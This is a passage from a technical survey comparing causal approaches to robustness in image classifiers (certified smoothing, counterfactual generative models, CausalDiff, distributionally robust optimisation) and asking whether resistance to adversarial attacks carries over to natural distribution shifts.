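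Smoothing needs continuous inputs, but attacks on text replace whole words. CISS therefore converts the text into a vector and calculates how far any combination of listed substitutions could move it. If this distance is less than the radius R, no combination of them can change the prediction. Training reduces the distance and increases R.

CISS certified the correct answer for 90.58% of Yelp reviews and 76.45% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 83.81% and 69.20% for the best earlier methods. A real attack lowered its accuracy to 91.72% and 78.29%, which are just above the certified figures, as they should be if the proofs are sound. The same attack lowered an undefended language model's accuracy on IMDB to 5.68%. The guarantee covers only substitutions from the list, not other changes such as rewriting a sentence.

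Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) give the causal part a clearer role in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*. Their method, GLEAN, trains an encoder with the penalty from invariant risk minimisation, then applies smoothing to the encoder's output. They build the encoder so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. Any change to the image smaller than R therefore moves the representation by less than R, so a certificate of radius R for the representation also holds for the image. If the encoder could stretch distances by up to a factor of L, the certified radius for the image would be R/L.

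Qiao and colleagues also prove that two images from different environments receive the same prediction and radius if they have the same representation. This is true of any classifier that uses only the representation. The difficult step is giving a red 7 and a green 7 the same representation, for which they rely on invariant risk minimisation, which has the weaknesses described earlier. The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct in a new environment.

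The table shows the percentage of test images from new environments that each method classified correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The baseline at each radius is the best of four smoothing methods.

| Dataset | Best other method, r = 0 | GLEAN, r = 0 | Best other method, r = 0.25 | GLEAN, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 27.2 | 64.3 | 10.5 | 53.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 31.0 | 62.0 | 26.0 | 51.0 |
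| DomainNet | 33.0 | 63.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |

The advantage is already 30 points or more at r = 0, where there is no attack. It comes mainly from handling the change of environment, which the other methods are not designed to do. On Colored MNIST, removing the invariance penalty greatly reduced certified accuracy, while removing the limit on the encoder made little difference. This is good evidence that the causal part of GLEAN helps, but it helps by reducing reliance on colour when colour's correlation with the label reverses, and the resistance to attack comes from smoothing.

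### How much does the causal part add?

For image classifiers without certificates, most of the robustness comes from adversarial training. It raises accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from about zero to between 43% and 53%, and the causal terms usually add one to four points. Combining CiiV with adversarial training gives a larger gain of 11 points, but CiiV is a random defence whose evaluation is doubtful. Every version in CausalAdv's published comparison of its terms includes the loss on attacked images, so the comparison does not show how much robustness the style terms could provide alone.

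Differences between laboratories are as large as most of these gains. With standard adversarial training of WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues obtained 49.58% and Kim and colleagues obtained 45.6%. Adding the correction for attacked features raised the 45.6% to 49.5%, about the same as Zhang and colleagues' result with standard training. Only comparisons within one paper, with the same training schedule, can show the effect of a causal term.

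More training data has a larger effect. Adding 200,000 generated images raised HICAT with a WRN-28-10 from 54.56% to 61.32%. Luo and colleagues compare this with a non-causal method from 2021 that reached 61.38% on the same kind of network, using 100 million generated images and 20 times as many passes through the data. HICAT also used a different, later training recipe, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its causal part. With a larger network, HICAT reached 62.17%.

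By then, methods with no causal motivation had achieved much higher accuracy under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by scaling up adversarial training and improving the generated training images. A causal term might still add a point or two at that scale. To show that causality was the reason, an experiment would need a control that used the same amount of computation but assigned content and style, or object and background, at random.

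## What do causal generative models add?

Most of the defences described so far add a causal term to a classifier's training. A generative model instead learns to produce images. If its parts match the mechanisms behind real photographs, it can create training images, such as cows on beaches, that break a misleading correlation. It can also classify an image by finding the label that best accounts for it.

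### Recombining shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, build each image with three generators. The shape generator produces a mask m, which is close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere. The texture generator produces a foreground f that fills the frame with, say, elephant skin. The background generator produces a scene b with no object in it. A fixed formula combines them:

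x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Each generator receives its own class label, so a user can ask for the shape of a cat, the texture of an elephant and the background of a baseball game. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet allow a billion such combinations.

Photographs don't have separate labels for shape and texture, so the training has to separate the two. For ImageNet, all three generators start from BigGAN, a pretrained image generator, and their combined image has to match the one BigGAN produces from the same label and noise. Other losses push the mask towards 0 or 1, make the foreground resemble a grid of small patches cut from the object, and penalise the background generator when a pretrained detector finds an object in its output.

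Sauer and Geiger removed these losses one at a time and measured the inception score, which is higher for images that are varied and easy to recognise. BigGAN scored 202.9 and the full network 130.2. Without the texture loss, the score rose to 198.4, but the mask covered about 90% of the image, so the texture generator was producing whole photographs. Without the background loss, the background generator did the same. Separating the parts therefore makes the images less realistic.

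Sauer and Geiger tested whether the images help a classifier, using three variants of MNIST with ten classes. In the first variant's training images, the colour of a digit indicates its class. The double-coloured variant adds a background colour that also indicates the class, and Wildlife MNIST replaces both colours with textures. In the test images for all three, only shape indicates the class. The table shows test accuracy, where guessing would give 10%.

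| Training | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five environments | not tested | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Original and ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Original and recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Extra images from an ordinary generator barely helped, because it reproduces the correlations in its training data. The improvement must therefore come from the recombination rather than from the extra images.

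The comparison with IRM is less even, because Sauer and Geiger specified in advance that shape determines the label, whereas IRM has to discover this from the environments. In a further experiment, they dropped that assumption and trained three classifiers on recombined double-coloured digits, each to recognise one component. They then compared the classifiers' accuracy across environments in which the colours matched the class 90%, 95% and 100% of the time. Accuracy stayed at about 85% for shape, but rose from 59% to 65% for digit colour and from 82% to 90% for background colour. This identifies shape as the stable feature, although Sauer and Geiger still specified the components in advance.

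On ImageNet, the method changes what a classifier relies on but does not make it more accurate. Sauer and Geiger gave a ResNet-50 three outputs, one for each component. On pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, the shape output favoured shape 54.8% of the time, compared with 21.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On ordinary photographs, the average of the three outputs was 74.0% accurate, down from 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

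The benefit with unfamiliar backgrounds was also small. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy with random backgrounds rose from 78.9% to 80.1%. The accuracy gap between backgrounds typical of the class and random ones narrowed from 7.3 points to 3.3, but mostly because accuracy with typical backgrounds fell from 86.2% to 83.4%.

### Counterfactual versions of a real image

The recombined images are generated from noise sampled by a computer, so the noise does not need to be inferred. But showing how a particular patient's brain scan would look if the patient were older requires all three counterfactual steps, including inferring the noise from the scan. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) does this with a neural network for each mechanism and a causal graph that the user supplies.

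For single numbers such as age, they use networks that can run backwards, which gives the noise exactly. For images, an encoder estimates a short noise code z, and a decoder μ predicts the image from z and the image's direct causes pa. In their experiments, changing the causes to pa′ gives the counterfactual image

x′ = x + μ(z, pa′) − μ(z, pa).

A decoder of this kind tends to produce blurry images, but the formula uses only the difference between two of them, so it preserves the fine detail of the original.

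Their main test uses handwritten digits in which the thickness t of the strokes affects the brightness i:

i = 64 + 191 σ(2t − 5 + 0.5u), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

Suppose a digit has thickness 2 and brightness 136. The noise u must then be 1, which makes the digit brighter than the typical 115 for that thickness. If we change the thickness to 3 and keep the same noise, the brightness becomes 220, which is still above the typical 204 for the new thickness.

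Pawlowski and colleagues wrote the equations, so they could compare generated counterfactuals with the true ones. The table shows the average error per pixel for three models when they reconstruct an image and when the thickness increases by 2.

| Model | Reconstruction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Image unrelated to thickness and brightness | 4.50 | 41.6 |
| Image depends on both, but brightness does not depend on thickness | 4.26 | 31.8 |
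| Full causal graph | 4.43 | 17.6 |

The second model reconstructed images best, but its counterfactual error was almost twice the full model's because it thickened the strokes without brightening them. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a model's counterfactuals are accurate.

Pawlowski and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans from the UK Biobank. Raising a person's age in the model enlarged the fluid-filled ventricles and slightly shrank the brain, but preserved the pattern of folds. These changes are plausible, but there is no true image to compare them with. The researchers suggest using a second scan of the same person a few years later as an approximate check.

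### Classifying with a model of manipulations

A generative classifier learns the distribution of images in each class, p(x | y), and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) adds two hidden causes of the image: M, which represents whatever someone could manipulate, such as a digit's position, and Z, which represents everything else, such as handwriting. Moving a digit changes M but not the mechanism that produces an image from Y, Z and M.

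Their model, deep CAMA, treats unaltered training images as the result of the intervention do(m = 0) and learns to make them probable:

p(x, y | do(m = 0)) = p(y) ∫ p(x | y, z, m = 0) p(z) dz.

If the training data also include manipulated images, the model infers M for each of them without any record of what the manipulation was. To classify a new image, it estimates m and then compares how well each label accounts for the image. It can also adapt to unlabelled test images by retraining only the parts connected to M, because the effects of Y and Z should not have changed.

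An ordinary network trained on digits shifted in one direction became worse at recognising digits shifted in the other, whereas CAMA remained robust to both. When trained only on centred digits, CAMA was slightly better than the ordinary network on vertical shifts, and adapting to one per cent of the shifted test images was enough to make it much better. Most of this advantage therefore comes from adapting to the test images, which the ordinary network did not do. A network that also adapted would be a fairer comparison.

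The evidence on attacks is weaker. Adaptation raised accuracy on attacked digits by 20 to 40 points, but the model adapted using all of the attacked test images. In a second test, on photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, Zhang, Zhang and Li measured accuracy on the same adversarial examples before and after adaptation, so the attacker could not respond to the adapted model. They acknowledge that their design leaves out attacks that depend on the label and the model under attack, because nothing affects M in their graph.

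CAMA also scales poorly. It recognises only about a third of CIFAR-10 images even without an attack, and *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that AutoAttack reduced this to 3.4%. CAMA's robustness also depends on the accuracy of its graph. In simulated data, it tolerated one or two misplaced variables but became much less robust when more were misplaced.

A generative classifier may be able to cope with natural shifts without a separate variable for manipulations. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested classifiers based on diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images by gradually removing the noise. These classifiers consistently did better under distribution shift than ordinary ones, without information about which correlations were spurious. The proposed explanation is that generative models have to account for the whole input.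 An ordinary classifier can recognise most cows in its training data from the grass, but a model that generates photographs of cows also has to learn what the cow looks like.

This explanation does not extend to attacks, as the earlier example with 101 features showed.

### Separating the causes of the label

CausalDiff uses a diffusion model with a different graph. Its hidden variable S contains the features that determine the category, such as a horse's eyes and nose, and affects both the label and the image. Z contains features such as coat colour and background, and affects only the image. Training maximises

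I(X; S, Z) + I(Y; S) − I(S; Z) − λ I(X; S, Z),

where I is mutual information. The first two terms reward S and Z for describing the image and S for predicting the label. The third penalises overlap between S and Z, and the last discourages them from storing unimportant detail. The first and last terms contain the same quantity, but training approximates them with two different bounds, so they do not simply cancel.

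Classifying an image takes three steps:

1. Purify the image, by adjusting its pixels to make it more probable under the diffusion model.
2. Search for the values of S and Z from which the model best reproduces the purified image.
3. Predict the label from S alone.

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and the ℓ2 attacks can make changes with a total length of up to 0.5. RDC is an earlier defence that also uses a diffusion model.

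| Method | Unaltered | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | AutoAttack, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDC | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| CausalDiff | 90.2 | 83.0 | 86.3 |
| CausalDiff without purification | 91.2 | 69.1 | 85.0 |
| Purification and an ordinary classifier | 83.2 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| CausalDiff's encoder alone | 92.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last row, the most informative about causality, is for the encoder that estimates S in a single pass. It was trained with the same objective that separates S from Z, but AutoAttack defeats it every time. Learning to separate the causes of the label is therefore not enough for robustness. The robustness comes from the search and the purification, although the separation helps a little. When there was no purification, removing the penalty on overlap lowered accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 69.1% to 65.0%, or by 21 of 512 images.

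The 83.0% may be too high, because purification and search both use random noise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues let the attacker compute gradients through the whole procedure, which is the right approach. They also tried an attack that averages over 20 random draws, which left CausalDiff with 88.5% accuracy. But that attack is weak, since it left DiffPure, another diffusion-based defence, with 81.4% accuracy, while AutoAttack reduced DiffPure to 53.1%.

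*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that AutoAttack can itself be unreliable against such defences. Under a different attack that used exact gradients, DiffPure's accuracy fell from a published 70.64% to 55.96%, and a similar defence's accuracy fell from 90.10% to 40.97%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also cites tests that found the benefits of diffusion models had been overestimated.

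Some of the comparison figures are puzzling too. Two versions of CausalAdv scored 8.8% and 24.4% under the ℓ∞ attack in the CausalDiff tests, but the CausalAdv paper reported 51.6% and 54.1%.

CausalDiff takes 4.97 seconds to classify one small image on an A6000 graphics card, about 450 times as long as an ordinary network. The search for S and Z takes up almost all of that time. On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff was 3.1 percentage points more accurate than RDC under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 65.6%, compared with 80.5% for RDC.

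### The same data, different counterfactuals

Models can agree on all the data and still disagree about counterfactuals. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) show this with two small models in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models*. Suppose a coin flip assigns a patient to an old or a new scanner, and y is the relative brightness of the scan. The noise u is uniform between 0 and 1.

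| Model | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| A | y = u − 1 | y = u |
| B | y = −u | y = u |

In both models, brightness is uniform between −1 and 0 on the old scanner and between 0 and 1 on the new one. If a patient's old scan has a brightness of −0.2, then u, and so the predicted brightness on the new scanner, is 0.8 under Model A and 0.2 under Model B. Scanning the same patients on both machines would show which model, if either, is right.

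Model A keeps patients in the same order of brightness and model B reverses it. If there is no hidden confounder and brightness always increases with a one-dimensional noise term, model B is ruled out and the counterfactual is unique:

y′ = F_new⁻¹(F_old(y)),

where F is the cumulative distribution of brightness on each scanner. A patient at the 80th percentile on the old scanner stays at the 80th percentile on the new one.

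An image has many pixels and many noise terms, so the noise has no single order for a model to preserve. For example, if two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a model can rotate them by 90 degrees for one scanner and not for the other. The distribution of images from each scanner stays the same, but the counterfactuals change. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that when the noise has several dimensions, fitting observational data cannot, in general, determine the counterfactuals. They propose estimating how large the resulting errors could be before relying on a learned model.

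Further assumptions can restore uniqueness. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) assumes that, given the direct causes, each value of the noise produces a different outcome, so the noise can be recovered from the outcome. If the outcome is a single number that always rises or always falls with the noise, then having either no hidden confounder or a strong instrumental variable with enough distinct values is enough. The paper's result for outcomes with several dimensions uses observed variables that satisfy the backdoor criterion and vary enough. Such variation can help because it changes the distribution of the noise, and a rotation that leaves one distribution unchanged may alter another.

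The ambiguity is less serious for generating training data than for answering questions about one patient. Suppose a generative model includes disease as a cause of the image, and a user converts every scan from the old machine into one from the new machine. Two models that fit the data perfectly may disagree about each patient, but they produce the same distribution of images across all patients with the disease, so a classifier would learn the same thing from either. The choice between models matters if they omit disease and the user copies the label from each original scan. If ill patients have the brightest scans on both machines, one model may keep their scans bright while the other makes them dark, and a classifier trained on the dark scans would learn the wrong rule.

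### Diffusion-generated images as a remedy for shift

Newer image generators make recombination easier. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) cuts the main object out of each training photograph and uses a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds around it. The method discards any result in which a detector can no longer find the object. It avoids training separate generators for shape and texture, but someone must still decide that the object matters and the background does not.

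*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) looks for a classifier's mistakes more directly. The generator alters an image to push the classifier's prediction towards a different class. A teacher, which may be a person, then supplies causal knowledge that the data lack by checking whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it has not, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. For example, if adding a ruler to a photograph of harmless skin makes the classifier predict "malignant", training on the altered photograph teaches the classifier to ignore rulers.

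*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) tested similar methods on chest X-rays. It selected training images so that patients' sex was strongly correlated with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, then added either counterfactual versions of real scans or new samples from the same generative models. The synthetic images improved the classifier's performance on test data that lacked the correlation. The comparison is useful because new samples can also break the correlation if the user sets sex and disease independently, without inferring any patient's noise.

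*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) adapts pretrained generators to a causal graph, which reduces the amount of medical data needed. Xing, Rasal and colleagues report that the resulting images can reveal and reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. The survey *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a method that trains a network to represent a scan similarly to a counterfactual version of it, generated as if it came from another scanner. This method was more robust to changes of scanner than standard ways of learning from unlabelled images, especially for scanners with little data.

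Counterfactual images can also be used to test classifiers before deployment. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared classifiers' performance on generated chest X-rays and mammograms with their performance under matching real shifts. Results on the generated images predicted the direction and relative size of the real changes, and ranked the classifiers more accurately overall than results on standard image corruptions did. Because the test measures average performance, it can succeed even if individual counterfactuals are wrong. It covers only shifts that the generative model represents, such as a known change of scanner.

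## Does robustness to attack carry over to natural shifts?

If attacks and natural shifts expose the same weakness, training a model to resist one should help it with the other. Both kinds of training can minimise the largest expected loss over a set of distributions, which statisticians call distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). They differ in which distributions the set contains.

### A disc and a line

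A distance-based set contains every distribution within a given distance of the training distribution. The Wasserstein distance, a common choice, measures how far the data must move to turn one distribution into another. An intervention-based set contains every distribution that the chosen interventions can produce, however far it is from the training distribution.

Suppose a risk factor X affects the severity Y of a disease, with Y = X + noise, and consider only shifts that add a constant to each variable. Each shift is then a point in the plane, with the change in X on the horizontal axis and the change in Y on the vertical axis. The training data are at the origin, and a shift's Wasserstein distance is its distance from the origin, so a distance-based set of radius 0.5 is a disc. Raising X by intervention raises Y by the same amount, so the interventions on X form an infinite diagonal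 line.

Neither set contains the other. A population whose risk factor is higher by 3 is at (3, 3), which is on the line but outside the disc, 4.2 from the origin. A new treatment that lowers everyone's severity by 0.4 is at (0, −0.4), which is inside the disc but off the line, because the treatment changes the mechanism for Y. The sets overlap only on the part of the line where X changes by 0.35 or less.

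*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes adversarial training as DRO with a Wasserstein set. But an attacker changes the inputs and leaves the labels unchanged, so the attacks in this picture lie on the horizontal axis between −0.5 and 0.5. That segment meets the diagonal only at the origin, so apart from that point, no attack on X here produces the same distribution as an intervention on X.

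Images are different because the label affects the pixels. A set of shifts that allowed every intervention on an image would include all the attacks, but also changes that erase the object, which no classifier can handle. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen therefore allow only shifts in style features, and measure their size relative to the natural variation in style. They prove that for small shifts of size ξ, the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus √ξ times a penalty on how much the loss varies among pictures of the same object. A large change in brightness can be a small shift by this measure, even though it changes every pixel and moves the image far outside an attacker's norm ball.

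### Evidence from 204 ImageNet models

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks, many of them trained to resist attacks or image corruptions. A more accurate network usually does better on new data too, so they fitted a curve to the ordinary networks and measured how far above it each of the others lay, a difference they call effective robustness.

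Effective robustness to attacks had almost no correlation (r = −0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. For corruptions such as noise and blur, the correlation was still weak (r = 0.24).

Adversarial training did help with video. Taori and colleagues compared a network's accuracy on one frame with its accuracy on the worst of the nearly identical frames around it. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the curve on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. Some transfer is to be expected, since neighbouring frames differ by small changes to many pixels. The gain was of little practical use, because adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary ones, by 8.5 and 0.7 points.

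Small changes are only part of the explanation, however. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained network was 22.7 points above the curve and 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinarily trained counterpart.

### Why resisting attacks can increase reliance on spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analyse a linear model in which Y depends only on core features, while spurious features merely correlate with them. If a predictor has weights θ, an attacker with budget ε can increase the size of its error by ε‖θ‖_q. The meaning of ‖θ‖_q depends on the attack. It is the largest weight for an ℓ1 attack, which limits the total change over all features, the Euclidean length of the weights for ℓ2, and the sum of their absolute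 values for ℓ∞. With normally distributed data, the expected loss under attack is

σ² + 2√(2/π) ε σ ‖θ‖_q + ε² ‖θ‖_q²,

where σ² is the mean squared error without an attack.

Suppose there is one core feature C and one spurious feature S, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Y is C plus noise with variance 1. The table compares a predictor that uses only C with one that averages the two features.

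| Situation | C | (C + S)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| ℓ1 attack, ε = 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.58 |
| ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.82 |
| ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.5 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| ℓ∞ attack, S on a scale three times as large | 2.05 | 1.77 |
| No attack, correlation falls to 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| No attack, correlation reverses to −0.8 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the average is more robust because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. Adversarial training would therefore produce a predictor that does worse when the correlation no longer holds. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every feature by ε at once, so spreading the weight doesn't help unless the spurious feature has a larger scale, which lets the model use it with a smaller weight.

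The theorem assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, which is roughly true of an animal and its background but not of an animal and its colour. It also describes the loss that adversarial training aims to minimise, rather than what a network learns from a finite dataset.

### Birds on the wrong background

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by comparing 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones. Half of the 20 were trained against ℓ2 attacks and half against ℓ∞ attacks.

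One test used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. In 95% of the training images, landbirds appear on land and waterbirds on water. Half the test images break this pattern. The researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a final linear layer on Waterbirds. The unusual backgrounds reduced accuracy more for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks than for the ordinary network of the same design.

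ImageNet-9 gave similar results. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy was 9.7% lower, in relative terms, when an object's background came from an image of a random class instead of another image of its own class. The drop was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained against the strongest ℓ2 attacks. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks lost more accuracy in absolute terms than the ordinary networks did, but only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks did.

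These differences fit the theory, but adversarial training also makes networks less accurate in general. The ResNet-50 with the 18.9% reduction had 56.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary one. A network that is worse at recognising birds may rely on the background for that reason alone.

Moayeri and colleagues tried to adjust for differences in ImageNet accuracy by dividing each network's accuracy on shifted images by its ImageNet accuracy. The ratio was about the same for all networks on corrupted images, where object and background deteriorate together. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions, the ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks. This supports their explanation, although less accurate ordinary networks may also keep a smaller share of their accuracy on ObjectNet. Comparing adversarially trained networks with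 ordinary networks of equal ImageNet accuracy, as in Taori and colleagues' method, would be more convincing.

They also ran the reverse experiment, adding a spurious feature and measuring robustness. They tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green so that the tint indicated which half of the classes an image belonged to, then trained ordinary networks. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint became more reliable, provided the test images had the same correlation. The tint increased accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it increased accuracy without an attack.

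This result contradicts the claim that spurious features always make a network easier to attack. The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual attack limit of 8/255, so it was hard for an attacker to hide. A fainter tint might have had the opposite effect.

### When adversarial training helps

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, examine when the conflict disappears. Their model has a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious one that matches it with probability ζ. Each feature forms two normally distributed clusters, and its separability m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ measures how far apart they are relative to their spread. They train a linear classifier, use it to attack the training data, train a second classifier on the attacked data, and test both on data where the spurious feature is uncorrelated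 with the label.

Their results depend on the type of attack:

- If the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core one, training on either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks can reduce accuracy after the shift.
- If the correlation is moderate, ℓ∞ attacks can improve accuracy over a wide range of separabilities.
- If the correlation is strong but the core feature is easier to separate, ℓ∞ attacks can still help.

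To illustrate the last case, suppose the core clusters are centred at 2 and −2, the spurious ones at 1 and −1, and an attack moves every feature by 0.5 towards the wrong class. The core feature keeps three quarters of its separation and the spurious feature only half, so the second classifier benefits from relying more on the core feature. If the centres were swapped, it would benefit from relying more on the spurious feature under the same attack.

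Simulations with full adversarial training, in which the attack changes at every step, gave the same pattern. However, Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments on synthetic data with two features and used Waterbirds only as an illustration. They acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data, so practitioners can't yet use these conditions to predict whether adversarial training will help.

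*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* also shows a clear gain on real data. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings aimed at individual birds and tested them on soundscapes from seven places, where wind, other species and different microphones interfere. Adversarial training raised average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another. The largest gain was from 0.25 to 0.32, on a noisy dataset with many overlapping calls, while two datasets showed almost no change. Gains tended to be larger where the recordings differed more from the training data, although seven datasets are too few to establish this.

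It isn't clear that robustness to attack caused the improvement. The networks were trained on changes of up to 0.1, but changes of 0.05 aimed at the output still cut their performance by more than 99%. The training method also disturbs the network's weights, which is a form of regularisation that could help by itself, and the ordinary networks were trained without it. Comparisons with networks trained on random noise, and with networks trained with weight disturbances alone, would show how much the attacks contribute.

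### Limiting the size of an intervention

The disc includes shifts that no plausible intervention would cause, and the line includes shifts too large to expect. Singh and colleagues propose protecting only against the overlap. Someone who knows the domain names the variables Z that may shift, such as the patients' ages, and their method, RISe, minimises the worst expected loss over

Q = ν(Z) P(V∖Z | Z), with D(ν(Z) ‖ P(Z)) ≤ δ.

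V stands for all the variables, ν is the new distribution of Z, and D measures how far ν is from the old distribution. The variables outside Z keep their mechanisms. For example, if no age can become more than twice as common, the worst case is the half of patients, selected by age, on whom the model does worst. The method assumes no hidden confounders and that the variables in Z have no causes within the model.

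In a simulation with one cause and one effect of the outcome, ordinary training had the lowest error under small shifts in the cause, while RISe did well under both small and large shifts. Protecting against shifts in all the variables gave a high error at every shift size, and so did predicting from the cause alone. The causal predictor did poorly because the researchers deliberately fitted straight lines to a curved relation, and its worst-case guarantee requires the right function. They also tuned every method separately on each test environment, which isn't possible in practice.

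Two further experiments estimated how well a treatment policy would work in a new population. In data on 5,528 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, RISe predicted the policy's accuracy after a change in the patients' racial composition better than the alternatives did. The estimate that allowed every variable to shift had a mean squared error of about 0.7, compared with about 0.1 for the estimate that assumed no shift.

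In a sepsis simulator, where death scores −1 and discharge 1, the policy's estimated value was −0.04 with no shift. The worst case was −0.94 when every state variable could shift and −0.66 when only glucose levels could. Shifts in glucose alone are a subset of shifts in all the variables, so their worst case was bound to be milder, which doesn't necessarily make it a more accurate estimate.

None of these experiments included an attack on a model's inputs. The distance D in RISe compares how common each case is before and after the shift, so the set contains only reweighted versions of the training data. An attacked image is usually unlike anything in the training data, so no reweighting will produce it. RISe is a good way to make causal protection less extreme, but it does not also defend against attacks.

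Anchor regression protects against shifts that are limited in both direction and size. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) suggests choosing the size, which is set by the parameter γ, from a percentile of the error across values of the anchor. If the variables are normally distributed, the 95th percentile corresponds to γ = 3.84.

*Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) fixes the structural equations and lets only the noise distributions vary. In the example with the disc, changing the equation to Y = 0.9X + noise moves the data by at most 0.1, so an ordinary Wasserstein set of radius 0.5 includes this shift, but the paper's set excludes it. The paper's set does include the treatment that lowers everyone's severity by 0.4, since that amounts to a change in the noise. The method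 needs the equations, or good estimates of them, and assumes no hidden confounders.

### One cause or two?

Adversarial attacks and natural shifts both cause failures by changing features a model relies on, but the features are often different. An image's background is hard to alter with changes too small to see, but it can change completely when the model is used in another country. The many weak features in the example adapted from Tsipras and colleagues are stable across countries but fragile under attack. Adversarial training penalises a feature according to how easily an attacker can change it, regardless of whether its correlation with the label will last.

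The two problems overlap when the unstable features are also the fragile ones. This may be why adversarial training helps with neighbouring video frames, and perhaps with background noise in bird recordings. But the evidence is against a single cause that one remedy could fix, and the Waterbirds results suggest that a remedy for attacks can make a shift more harmful.

A more direct test would vary a cue's visibility and its stability separately. Researchers could add two artificial cues to the same photographs, a faint one whose relation to the label never changes and a conspicuous one whose relation reverses in the new environment. Adversarial training should discourage reliance on the faint cue, and invariance training should discourage reliance on the conspicuous one. If either kind of training removed reliance on both cues, the case for a common cause would be much stronger.

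## Must a robust system have learned a causal model?

A predictor that uses only stable causes keeps working under a wide class of shifts. Conversely, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent (a system that makes decisions to achieve a goal) chooses well under a large enough set of interventions, an observer can work out an approximate causal model of its environment from its choices alone. The agent must therefore have learned the information in that model, whatever its architecture or training method.

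### Regret and the assumptions

A policy π gives the agent's decision for each set of observations, and the utility U scores the result. Regret is the average utility that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy π*:

δ = E[U | π*] − E[U | π].

The theorem requires the agent to have low regret after every intervention in a large set. The set includes interventions that change a variable by a rule that depends only on its current value, for example by fixing it, shifting it or switching yes to no. It also includes random mixtures of these changes, and interventions that hide some of the agent's observations. The agent knows which intervention is in force but cannot retrain.

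The observer must know the utility function and the list of relevant variables, which must include all common causes. The agent's decision must affect the utility only directly, as in classification, where the chosen label doesn't alter the image. The best decision must depend on how the environment's variables are distributed, since otherwise the agent could ignore them. Even then, the theorem has exceptions that depend on exact coincidences, such as when a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and the utility depends only on the outcome's average.

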